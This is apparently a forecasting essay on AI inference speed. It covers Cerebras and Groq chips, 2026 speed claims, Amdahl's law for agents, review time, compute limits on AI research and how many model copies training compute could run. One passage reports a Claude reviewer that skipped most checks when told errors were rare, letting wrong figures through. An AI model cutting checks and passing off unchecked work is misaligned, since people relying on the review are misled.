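The 23 wafers have room for little more than the weights, but the system must also store key-value caches. With 100,000 tokens of context, one copy of Llama 3 70B has a 33-gigabyte cache, which would fill three quarters of a wafer's memory. The main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up only 89 megabytes for the same length of text, so one wafer could hold the main caches of several hundred copies. An estimate for a system with on-chip memory should therefore start with the total size of the model's weights and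 the number of bytes the model stores per token of context.

### A model in a pipeline

Cerebras gives each wafer a few consecutive layers of the model, an arrangement that Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, describes for OpenAI's models. Suppose the trillion-weight model has 92 layers, so that each of the 23 wafers holds four. The system then generates text as follows:

1. The operator loads the weights once, and they stay on the wafers.
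2. The first wafer runs a token through layers 1 to 4 and sends the result, a list of numbers, to the second wafer, which runs layers 5 to 8, and so on.
3. The output of the last wafer determines the new token, which goes back to the first wafer to start the next pass.

If the list of numbers has 16,000 entries of two bytes each, the WSE-3's link transmits it in 0.2 microseconds. Each crossing also has a fixed delay of about 5 microseconds, so 23 crossings take about 115 microseconds. Each layer occupies a quarter of a wafer, and reading its weights takes at most 2 microseconds, or 184 microseconds for all 92 layers. The total is about 0.3 milliseconds per token, or some 3,300 tokens per second. This speed is an upper limit because the estimate leaves out arithmetic, exchanging results between parts of a wafer, and reading caches.

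A pipeline of GPUs doesn't speed up a copy, but Cerebras can use a pipeline because each wafer finishes its reading in microseconds. A pipeline also needs little communication between chips. In this example the data leaves a wafer once every four layers, whereas GPUs that share every matrix exchange results several times in each layer. The wafer's 900,000 cores (small processors) also exchange results within a layer, but over wires on the same piece of silicon.

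A single copy uses only one wafer at a time, so the other 22 are idle. To keep them all busy, the operator must run at least 23 copies at different stages of the pipeline. The extra copies don't slow the first one down, so a wafer cluster makes economic sense for a service with many simultaneous users, but it makes very little sense for running a single fast copy.

Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, puts three improved wafers in one rack. According to Cerebras (2026), each new wafer has twice the arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth of the old one, and the delay between wafers falls from 5 microseconds to as little as 2. The company says the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as its predecessor and names memory bandwidth as the determining factor. But nearly everything else doubled too, so the speed-up is not evidence that memory bandwidth was the bottleneck. In the example above,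 the crossings and the reading would together take 138 microseconds, less than half as long as before.

Cerebras also says clusters of CS-4s can support models with more than 50 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, 50 trillion weights would fill about 1,140 wafers. In a simple pipeline, the crossings between wafers alone would take 2.3 milliseconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 440 tokens per second.

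### Groq's chips and Nvidia's LPX rack

A layer of the trillion-weight model takes up 11 gigabytes, which fills the memory of 22 Groq 3 chips. Groq's designers therefore have to split each layer across chips as well as arrange the layers in a pipeline, which makes the delay between chips much more important. They have reduced this delay to 0.35 microseconds, about a third of Erdil's figure for Nvidia's GPUs.

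A GPU determines many things while a program is running, such as which data to keep in its fast memory, so the timing of each step varies. Groq left out the circuits that do this. Its compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes the exact clock cycle of every operation in advance. The chips share a virtual clock, so a chip can forward data to its neighbour without first checking whether the neighbour is ready.

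Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 Groq chips meant to work with a rack of Rubin GPUs, which have much more memory. Nvidia has shown three ways to divide the work. In the simplest, the GPUs process the question and build the cache, and the Groq chips generate the answer. In the second, the GPUs keep the cache and run the part of each layer that uses earlier text, while the Groq chips run the rest of the layer, which contains most of the weights. This saves scarce on-chip memory, but data has to travel between the two kinds of chip in every layer. The third is speculative decoding, in which a small model on the Groq chips proposes tokens and a large model on the GPUs checks them.

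Nvidia says these methods give a three- to fivefold gain over Rubin alone for a model with two trillion weights and 400,000 tokens of context. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. Nvidia's target for the rack at its March launch was up to 1,500 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). That target is probably a better guide for large models than the higher speeds Nvidia has since reported for a small one.

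### Speeds reached in 2026

OpenAI released Codex-Spark, its first model to run on Cerebras chips, on 12 February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a smaller version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. It started as a research preview for subscribers to the Pro plan, handled only text, and had a context limit of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI warned that users might have to queue when demand was high.

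Six months later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol, which it then called its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 13 August 2026). This was up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service, and only selected customers got access. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, more than four times as long as in the 23-wafer example. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from a larger model and how much from arithmetic, long texts or communication within the wafers.

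Ultrafast is the name of a service, though, not a type of hardware. OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast mode for the stronger GPT-6 Astra on 29 September (Shivam 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). The mode runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Nvidia's post *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris 2026), which also credits OpenAI's own models with helping to optimise the software. A Chinese report, IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务* (2026), gives a speed of up to 300 tokens per second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That is up to 8 times the Standard speed, compared with up to 6 times for customers who connect their own programs.

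The GPU result is within the 250 to 350 tokens per second that large open models reach in benchmarks. OpenAI may have used GPUs for Astra because the model needs more wafers than the company had available, but this is a guess because the model's size is secret. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* lists Ultrafast for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that performs almost as well.

Small models have reached much higher speeds. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on the CS-4 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 117 billion weights, of which about 5 billion are active. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on the LPX rack for the dense Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens.

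| Date (2026) | Model | Chips | Tokens per second per user | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000 | Smaller model, research preview |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | Limited preview |
| August | GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Maker's own test |
| August | Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Outside test, one request at a time |
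| September | GPT-6 Astra | Nvidia Blackwell | 300 | On sale to developers and some subscribers |

### How far ahead of GPUs

In 2024 Erdil observed that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips. The closest comparison from 2026 is the Gemma test, in which the LPX rack was four times as fast as the next-fastest public service (870 tokens per second). If that service also used specialised chips, the lead over GPUs was even larger. The lead therefore seems to have grown for small models, although the test conditions favoured the LPX.

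One reason for this growth is that specialised chips have improved in the properties that matter most for a single copy. Groq doubled the bandwidth and memory of each chip, and Cerebras doubled its bandwidth and more than halved the delay between wafers. GPUs have also gained a lot of bandwidth, but under the cube-root rule this has sped up their fastest copies much less. Newer mixture-of-experts models add to the effect because they read few weights per token. Fixed delays therefore make up more of each token's time on a GPU, and on-chip memory and precise scheduling reduce these delays.

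For the largest models, the evidence for a growing lead is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras is 2.5 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell, which is within Erdil's range for 2024. Astra may well be the larger model, in which case the chips account for only part of that difference. Eight B200s using TileRT, the specially compiled software, ran a GLM-5 model at 494 tokens per second, and GPT-5.6 Sol is only 1.5 times as fast. The bigger change since 2024 is that a leading developer has bought enough wafers to serve a frontier model on them.

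For a large model, it seems reasonable to forecast two to three times the top GPU speed if the developer has enough specialised chips. For a model with a few tens of billions of weights, four times or more is plausible. Text-diffusion models, which don't write token by token, can reach similar speeds on ordinary GPUs.

### How to read a speed claim

Cerebras says that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. Dividing the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B by 30 gives about 147 tokens per second for the GPU system, which is slow for such a small model. The fastest B200 benchmark for DeepSeek R1, which has seven times as many active weights, was 309 tokens per second. The CS-4 would be only about 14 times as fast as a GPU system that ran GPT-OSS-120B at that speed, and a well-tuned GPU system would presumably run it faster.

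Working out the baseline speed in this way is the most useful check on any claimed speed-up. OpenAI says Ultrafast is 14 times as fast as Standard, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol normally runs at about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI also sells a faster service for the same model, which runs at up to 2.5 times Standard speed, or about 134 tokens per second, according to its *Fast mode*. Ultrafast is only 5.6 times as fast as that. The baseline also matters in Er's comparison with Anthropic's models, which puts Ultrafast at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 but 5 times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. All these multiples are for generating text, and the time saved on whole tasks is smaller.

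The number of users during a test can affect the measured speed as much as the chip does. Artificial Analysis sent the LPX rack 50 requests one after another, on a private service with no other users, and took the median. The rival services were handling ordinary customers while they were tested. If the LPX test used all 256 chips, each produced only about 13 tokens per second, so a commercial operator would have to serve many users at once to cover the cost, and each user's speed might then be lower. To compare systems, a buyer needs the speed per user and the output per chip from the same run, since a system can reach a high value of either one by sacrificing the other.

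A chip maker's best demonstration can also be much faster than what outsiders measure. Nvidia showed Gemma 4 31B running at 10,996 tokens per second on stage, more than three times the independent result, and described the figure as self-reported. Speeds advertised as "up to" a given number are also maximums. For forecasters, a median over ordinary traffic at different times of day is a better estimate of typical speed.

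A speed measured on one model is a limited guide to the speed of the next, because models differ in size. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 Groq chips for its weights at 8 bits and fits easily in one rack, while a model with trillions of weights needs many racks. Nvidia (2026) states the context length for its Gemma result. Cerebras notes in its announcement that speed depends on context length, precision and how the operator serves the model, but gives none of these for its 4,400 tokens per second, so it is safest to assume that the figure is for a short text and few users.

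A Cerebras engineer told the Hot Chips conference that the new wafer has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. This compares a whole wafer with a single GPU, and a copy's speed doesn't rise in proportion to bandwidth. In the 92-layer example, even infinite bandwidth would raise the older WSE-3's limit only from about 3,300 to 8,700 tokens per second, because the crossings between wafers would take just as long.

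A speed's price indicates whether it is likely to be in everyday use. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode costs $300 per million output tokens, or $450 when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. One copy writing continuously at 300 tokens per second produces just over a million tokens an hour, so its output alone costs more than $300 an hour.

### What limits supply

OpenAI made its purchase in January 2026, when it announced a partnership with Cerebras. The agreement reportedly covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power over three years, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. To convert this into wafers, we can use the CS-4's power consumption, which 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives as 125 to 135 kilowatts for three wafers:

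750,000 kW / 43 kW per wafer ≈ 17,000 wafers

17,000 wafers / 23 wafers per model ≈ 750 sets of a trillion weights

The actual number of sets is probably lower, because cooling uses some of the power and caches need extra wafers. Storing the weights at 4 bits would nearly double the number. Even a few hundred sets would run many fast copies, but OpenAI won't have them all until late in the contract, and only if it takes the full amount.

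Capacity is short for now. On the sign-up page for the GPT-5.6 preview, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI says it will choose customers by availability and by how well their work suits the service. Cerebras began shipping the CS-4 only in the third quarter of 2026. Each chip also takes a whole wafer from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and demand for wafers keeps rising. Cerebras can get more text from each wafer by using its chips only for writing and leaving other processors to read the prompts. It has agreed with the chip maker AMD and the cloud company AWS that their processors can do this reading, which needs a lot of arithmetic and gains little from on-chip memory.

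Samsung makes Groq's chips (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*), so they don't compete with Nvidia's GPUs for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. The LPX rack entered full production in August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius expects to have the first ones running by the end of the year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding would use Groq chips. This is a supplier's forecast, but it indicates the scale Nvidia has in mind.

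Software slows adoption as well. Analysts told Network World (*Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture*) that companies may have to manage Cerebras systems separately from their GPUs, and that the direct links between wafers work only with Cerebras's own hardware. Cost is a more lasting limit. When OpenAI launched Codex-Spark, it said that GPUs still produce the cheapest tokens for general use. GPUs can also switch between training and serving as demand changes. Developers therefore have good reason to reserve specialised chips for work where speed is worth paying for, so a forecast shouldn't assume that every copy of a new system will run on them.

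## Converting tokens per second into time saved

GPT-5.6 Sol generates about 54 tokens per second in OpenAI's Standard service and up to 750 on Cerebras chips. The time saved on a job depends on how many tokens the job needs and how much of the time goes to other things, such as running tests or waiting for a person to check the result.

### Human-equivalent speed

Forecasters who compare an AI system's generation speed with a person's usually put the rate of human thought at 380 words per minute. At 1.33 tokens per word, human pace is

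380 × 1.33 / 60 ≈ 8.4 tokens per second

By this baseline, 54 tokens per second is about 6 times human pace and 750 is about 89 times.

The figure of 380 words per minute comes from Korba's research on inner speech. People who think silently use flashes of words instead of whole sentences, and spelling the same thoughts out in full would take about 4,200 words per minute. Forecasters prefer the lower figure partly because people read and listen at similar rates. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, uses a faster baseline. It equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, so a person thinks at 10 words per second, or 600 per minute.

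| Baseline | Words per minute | Tokens per second | 54 tokens per second is | 750 tokens per second is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 3.5 | 15 times human pace | 211 times |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 8 times | 113 times |
| Inner speech, flashes of words | 380 | 8.4 | 6 times | 89 times |
| AI 2027 | 600 | 13.3 | 4 times | 56 times |
| Inner speech, full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 0.6 times | 8 times |

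A human-equivalent speed means little unless the estimator states the baseline, because the choice of baseline changes the answer by a factor of 26. The answer also depends on the number of tokens per word, which is higher than 1.33 for code and technical prose. At two tokens per word, 750 tokens per second is only 59 times human pace on the baseline of 380 words per minute.

### How many words the job takes

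A ratio of speeds is a ratio of finishing times only if the model and the person need the same number of words. Otherwise, for the part of a job that consists of thinking and writing,

person's time / model's time = (model's speed / person's speed) × (person's words / model's words)

The second factor can be large. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task across 220 tasks, and GPT-5 finished 90 times as fast, in about 4.5 minutes. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that GPT-5 ran at roughly 65 tokens per second. At that speed, it could have written at most about 13,000 words per task, while a person thinking at 380 words per minute would get through 154,000 in 404 minutes. GPT-5's human-equivalent speed was only about 8, less than a tenth of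 the 90-fold difference in completion time.

Part of the gap comes from the time experts spent typing, formatting and opening files, and part comes from a difference in quality, since graders preferred GPT-5's work in only 39% of comparisons. The older GPT-4o was even faster, at 327 times the experts' speed, but won only 12.5% of its comparisons.

Models can also need more words than a person. If reasoning triples the number of tokens a model generates, the model takes three times as long at the same speed. But turning reasoning off doesn't always save time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 4 31B on data-analysis tasks with and without reasoning. The model averaged 18 turns per task with reasoning and 109 without it, mainly because the model without reasoning kept repeating file edits that failed. An estimator should count the tokens a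 model uses on complete tasks, including failed attempts.

### Amdahl's law

Faster generation shortens only the part of a job that consists of generation. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and the formula that bears his name is

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose generation takes 90% of a task's time and becomes 14 times as fast, as OpenAI advertises for Ultrafast:

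1 / (0.1 + 0.9/14) = 1 / 0.164 ≈ 6.1

When tokens are generated 14 times faster, a task that took 100 minutes takes about 16, including 10 minutes of work that didn't speed up. Even instant generation would leave those 10 minutes, so the whole task can become at most 10 times faster. This limit is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the original time spent generating tokens, here 0.9. Doubling the generation speed again, to 28 times the original, would save only about three more minutes.

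The share f depends on how fast the service generates tokens. In this example, generation takes 90% of the time on the slow service but 39% on the fast one. Using the 39% figure to predict the gain from moving from the slow service to the fast one would give a speed-up of 1.6 instead of 6.1.

Running the same tasks at two generation speeds, one twice the other, gives f, the share of the original time spent on generation. If the tasks take T₁ at the slower speed and T₂ at the faster, then f = 2 × (1 − T₂/T₁). If a job falls from 60 minutes to 40, generation took two thirds of the original time. The test works only if the model writes about the same amount at both speeds, so it needs many tasks to average out the variation.

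### Where an agent's time goes

An agent is a program in which a model works in a loop. The model writes a command, a tool such as a compiler or search engine runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The model usually waits while the tool runs.

In some measurements, the model takes up most of the running time. Yuan and colleagues ran two open models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two H100s. The model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time across five benchmarks, with the highest shares in data analysis and the lowest in questions that needed web searches. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that Agent S2, an agent that operates a desktop computer, spent 76% to 96% of its time on planning and reflection.

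Other groups found that tools take a much larger share. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that local commands took 39% of the time in its coding benchmarks. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13% to 48% of the time, with the highest share in terminal tasks, and *SPORK* (2026) reports 37% for a web-browsing benchmark. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took only 40% to 45% of the time on coding tasks, because starting up the agent and its isolated workspace took another 31% to 48%. Running test suites took the largest share of its agents' shell-command time.

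In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten kinds of agent and found that in five of them, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model. The most extreme case is an agent that does machine-learning research, where the experiments alone took 90% of the time.

The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares. Where a source gives only the tools' share, the table counts all the remaining time as the model's, which is the model's largest possible share.

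| Measurement | Kind of work | Model's share of the time | Speed-up with 14-fold faster generation | Limit with instant generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis | 96–98% | 9.2–11 | 25–50 |
| *OSWorld-Human* | Operating a desktop | 76–96% | 3.4–9.2 | 4.2–25 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Questions needing web searches | 71% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| *SPORK* | Web browsing | up to 63% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
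| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding | up to 61% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure* | Terminal tasks | up to 52% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding, with start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | up to 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These shares depend on the equipment as well as the work. Chang and colleagues also timed a desktop agent on tasks from the benchmark that *OSWorld-Human* used, and the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time. They point out that the same agent can look limited by its model or by its tools, depending on which is slow. The high shares that Yuan and colleagues measured partly reflect slow generation. In one of their tests, with 15 agents running, each got about 30 tokens per second, little more than half the speed of OpenAI's Standard service.

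Treating all of the model's time as generation causes only a small error, as long as the chips keep each agent's key-value cache in memory. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, reading new input then took 1.4% to 9% of the model's time. When they ran too many agents for the caches to fit in memory, the chips had to rebuild the caches repeatedly, and each agent's generation speed fell by up to two thirds.

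Averages also hide a few very slow tool calls. In *SPORK*'s web-browsing tests, the median call took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. An agent making 100 such calls can expect about six minutes of waiting from the slowest five alone. Multiplying the median by the number of calls would give an estimate of two minutes for all 100.

### Delays that appear when generation gets fast

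OpenAI's move to Cerebras chips with Codex-Spark is an example of Amdahl's law. Generation speed rose from about 65 tokens per second to nearly 1,000, and OpenAI's own servers became the bottleneck. An agent sends dozens of requests during one task, and the servers checked and processed the whole conversation again for each one.

If a model writes 300 tokens and the servers add a delay of half a second (an assumed figure), the request takes 5.1 seconds at 65 tokens per second, and the delay is a tenth of that. At 1,000 tokens per second, the request takes 0.8 seconds, and the delay is over 60% of it. Generation is 15 times as fast, but the whole request is only 6.4 times as fast.

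The remedy Yu and Nathan describe is to keep one connection open for the whole task and hold the earlier conversation in memory, so that the servers process only what is new. This made agents up to 40% faster from start to finish. Developers can therefore also shorten the part of a job that faster generation leaves unchanged. Chang and colleagues cut the total time spent on searches by 19% by storing the answers to repeated queries. Amdahl's limit applies when only the model gets faster, and a developer who pays for very fast generation has good reason to speed up the rest.

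### What Ultrafast saved on whole tasks

Cerebras has published two end-to-end timings of GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode. In the first, the model answered the 2,500 expert-level questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, for comparable accuracy. This sevenfold gain is a poor measure of the time the hardware saved, because the two runs used different models and different agent programs. Sol generated tokens 11 times as fast by Er's figure, so either it wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens or other delays made up the difference.

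The second test is much more useful because it keeps the model the same. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval tasks with and without Ultrafast, both times in OpenAI's Codex at a medium reasoning setting, and the faster service finished 5.6 times sooner. If generation was 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that it had taken up 88% of the original time:

f = (1 − 1/5.6) / (1 − 1/14) ≈ 0.88

Even with instant generation, these tasks would then finish at most 8.7 times faster. If the real figure was below the advertised maximum of 14, generation's share must have been higher. A higher reasoning setting would probably bring the overall gain closer to the gain in generation speed, because the model would write more between tool calls.

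OpenAI describes how its own staff use Ultrafast but gives no timings. Engineers use it during system failures to read logs, find the likely cause and prepare a fix. Researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning, and OpenAI expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds within one working day. That is plausible for experiments that consist mostly of running the model. If an experiment trains another model for eight hours on other chips, faster text generation shortens only the preparation and the analysis.

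### Human review and physical work

The 5.6-fold gain ends when the model hands over its work. In an office, somebody usually has to check it, and GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work. The paper considers an expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough. If that happens whenever the model's work fails to beat the expert's own, the average time is

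4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If generation and tool use together became 5.6 times as fast, the 4.5 minutes would shrink to 0.8 and the total to about 356 minutes, saving only four minutes in six hours. Improving the model's work would save far more. If the expert could accept 80% of the results instead of 39%, the total would fall to 194 minutes at the original speed.

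Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same figures to calculate a ceiling. If experts accepted every result after review, the speed-up would be 3.56, and with instant generation it would be about 3.7. A larger speed-up would require experts to review faster or skip some reviews.

Review time probably falls slowly as AI models improve. In Lijo's model, the best amount of time to spend checking grows with the logarithm of the error rate. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, each tenfold drop in the error rate saves only about 12 minutes, until errors are so rare that checking isn't worth the time.

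An AI reviewer could speed up this step as well, but it may miss errors for reasons that timing it wouldn't reveal. Lijo had a Claude model check short financial briefs against company filings. When he told it truthfully that 30% of the drafts contained an error, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it skipped most of the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Such a workflow looks faster only because it leaves errors for somebody else to deal with later.

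Physical work limits the overall speed-up most. If a laboratory experiment takes six weeks and the analysis takes one, instant analysis shortens the project from seven weeks to six, a speed-up of 1.17 times. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccines. AI could speed up their design, but people must still manufacture them and give them to each patient.

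### Whether compute for experiments caps AI research

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, but a fast AI system may not be able to speed it up without limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and these experiments need chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the dispute over this limit. One side holds that scarce compute for experiments would cap the gain from faster thinking. The other replies that better researchers get more out of the same compute. Sceptics answer that learning how to do so also takes experiments, and that the reply holds only once AI systems are already better researchers than people.

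The economists' version of the argument uses a standard formula for production from two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

pace of progress = ( ½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ )^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today. ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, no amount of thinking can raise the pace of progress above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. Epoch AI took an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would cap progress at about six times today's pace. The table also shows results for smaller increases in thinking.

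| ρ | 14 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 3.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 32 | no cap |

The two sides hardly disagree about a 14-fold speed-up, which makes research two to four times as fast across this range of ρ. Their dispute matters for increases of a thousandfold or more. No hardware in the previous sections could deliver such an increase for a single copy, though many copies together might achieve one.

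With ρ = −1, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking and half experiments. Higher values of ρ allow thinking to replace some of the experiments. The disagreement is over whether thinking can do this, because Amdahl's law assumes that a faster researcher runs the same experiments as a slow one.

Forethought argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason it gives is that economists estimated ρ in industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so the formula may not hold for thousandfold increases. This is a fair objection to the low caps, but it isn't evidence that the caps are high.

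Another reason is that algorithms kept improving just as fast over the past ten years, even though fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs were possible, as Forethought points out. The largest runs had grown much faster than the world's stock of chips. This counts against the view that only experiments near the largest scale matter. However, total compute grew enormously over the same years, so the record can't show what would happen if compute stood still while thinking sped up.

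Direct estimates don't settle the question either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on how four AI companies divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity above 1 means there is no cap, and an elasticity of 0 means extra thinking is worthless without extra compute. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but −0.10 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was not statistically different from 0.

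The second estimate is weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments per company never changed, but that number is the input whose effect they wanted to measure.

The best test of Forethought's claim about better-chosen experiments is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less chip time than the best expert on each problem to reach the same result (95% confidence interval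 1.15 to 4.37). The experiments ran one after another, so using less chip time also meant less waiting.

This answers the sceptics' point about timing, at least for small problems, because a model already chooses experiments better than experts do. It also makes a large difference to the estimate for a research agent. Suppose experiments take 90% of the time when an agent chooses them as well as the best expert:

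14-fold faster generation alone: 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/14) ≈ 1.1

better-chosen experiments alone: 1 / (0.9/2.3 + 0.1) ≈ 2.0

both together: 1 / (0.9/2.3 + 0.1/14) ≈ 2.5

Better judgement saves far more time here than faster text generation does. Faster generation may also improve judgement, since it lets an agent think 14 times as long about each experiment without any extra delay. Jaffe and Sherburn put no limit on how many tokens a model could use, but their main result doesn't show how much the extra thinking contributed.

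A factor of 2.3 is well below the tenfold or thirtyfold gains that Forethought considers possible. It has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results showed no similar acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback that fit on one chip, and it is unknown whether the same skill saves as much compute in experiments on thousands of chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed, and even AI 2027, which forecasts very fast progress, predicts that compute for experiments will become an increasingly important bottleneck. For a forecast about the next year or two, it seems reasonable to assume that better choices could cut experiment time by a factor of two to four, and to treat anything beyond that as speculation.

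Uses of compute other than experiments can also hold up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for running the AI researchers and compute for training their successors as separate bottlenecks. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, so if a system cuts two weeks of planning to a day, the next model arrives only about 1.15 times as fast. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model with shorter rounds of further training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much improvement this allows.

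## How many copies can run at once, and what extra copies gain

A developer that has just trained a leading model still has the chips it used for training. Training occupies thousands of chips for months, but a few dozen can run the finished model for many users at once. The length of the training run and the number of training tokens are enough to estimate how many copies the training chips could run, without knowing the model's size or the number of chips.

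### From training compute to copies

A model performs about two operations per weight to generate a token. Training on a token takes about six, because the chips run the same forward pass and then work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. With N weights and D training tokens,

training compute = 6·N·D

compute per generated token = 2·N

tokens that the training compute would generate = 6·N·D / (2·N) = 3·D

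N cancels out, so the compute used to train a model would be enough to generate three times as many tokens as the model learned from, whatever its size.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The same compute would generate three times as many, or 900 billion. One copy writing at the human pace of 8.4 tokens per second would take about 3,400 years to produce that much text, so 3,400 copies running at once would take about a year.

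To find how many copies can run at once, we also need the training time T, because a developer that trains faster has more chips. If each copy writes v tokens per second,

copies = 3·D / (T·v)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

3 × 20 trillion / 8.64 million = 6.9 million tokens per second

6.9 million / 8.4 = about 0.8 million copies at human pace

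This figure is too high because chips do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train models. If utilization is 40% in training and 8% to 13% in generation, the number of copies falls by a factor of three to five, to between 160,000 and 270,000. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumed a wider range of 5% to 30% for OpenAI's services in 2025. Applied here, that range would give 100,000 to 620,000 copies.

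The round figure of 200,000 copies at human pace measures total output. An operator would run fewer, faster copies. At about 50 tokens per second, each copy works six times as fast as a person thinks, and the same chips run about 34,000 of them. Either way, the copies would put in about 550 years of round-the-clock work each day. By the estimates in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, all the world's AI researchers together put in nearly 200.

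Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reached a similar number. They estimated that the compute used to train a frontier system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words per second, and they expect many millions within a few years. They expect this growth because developers who follow the Chinchilla scaling laws, the usual rule for spending a training budget, split any increase between a larger model and more data. With 100 times the compute, they train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as many tokens. Each copy then needs 10 times as much compute to run, so 100 times the compute can run 10 times as many copies.

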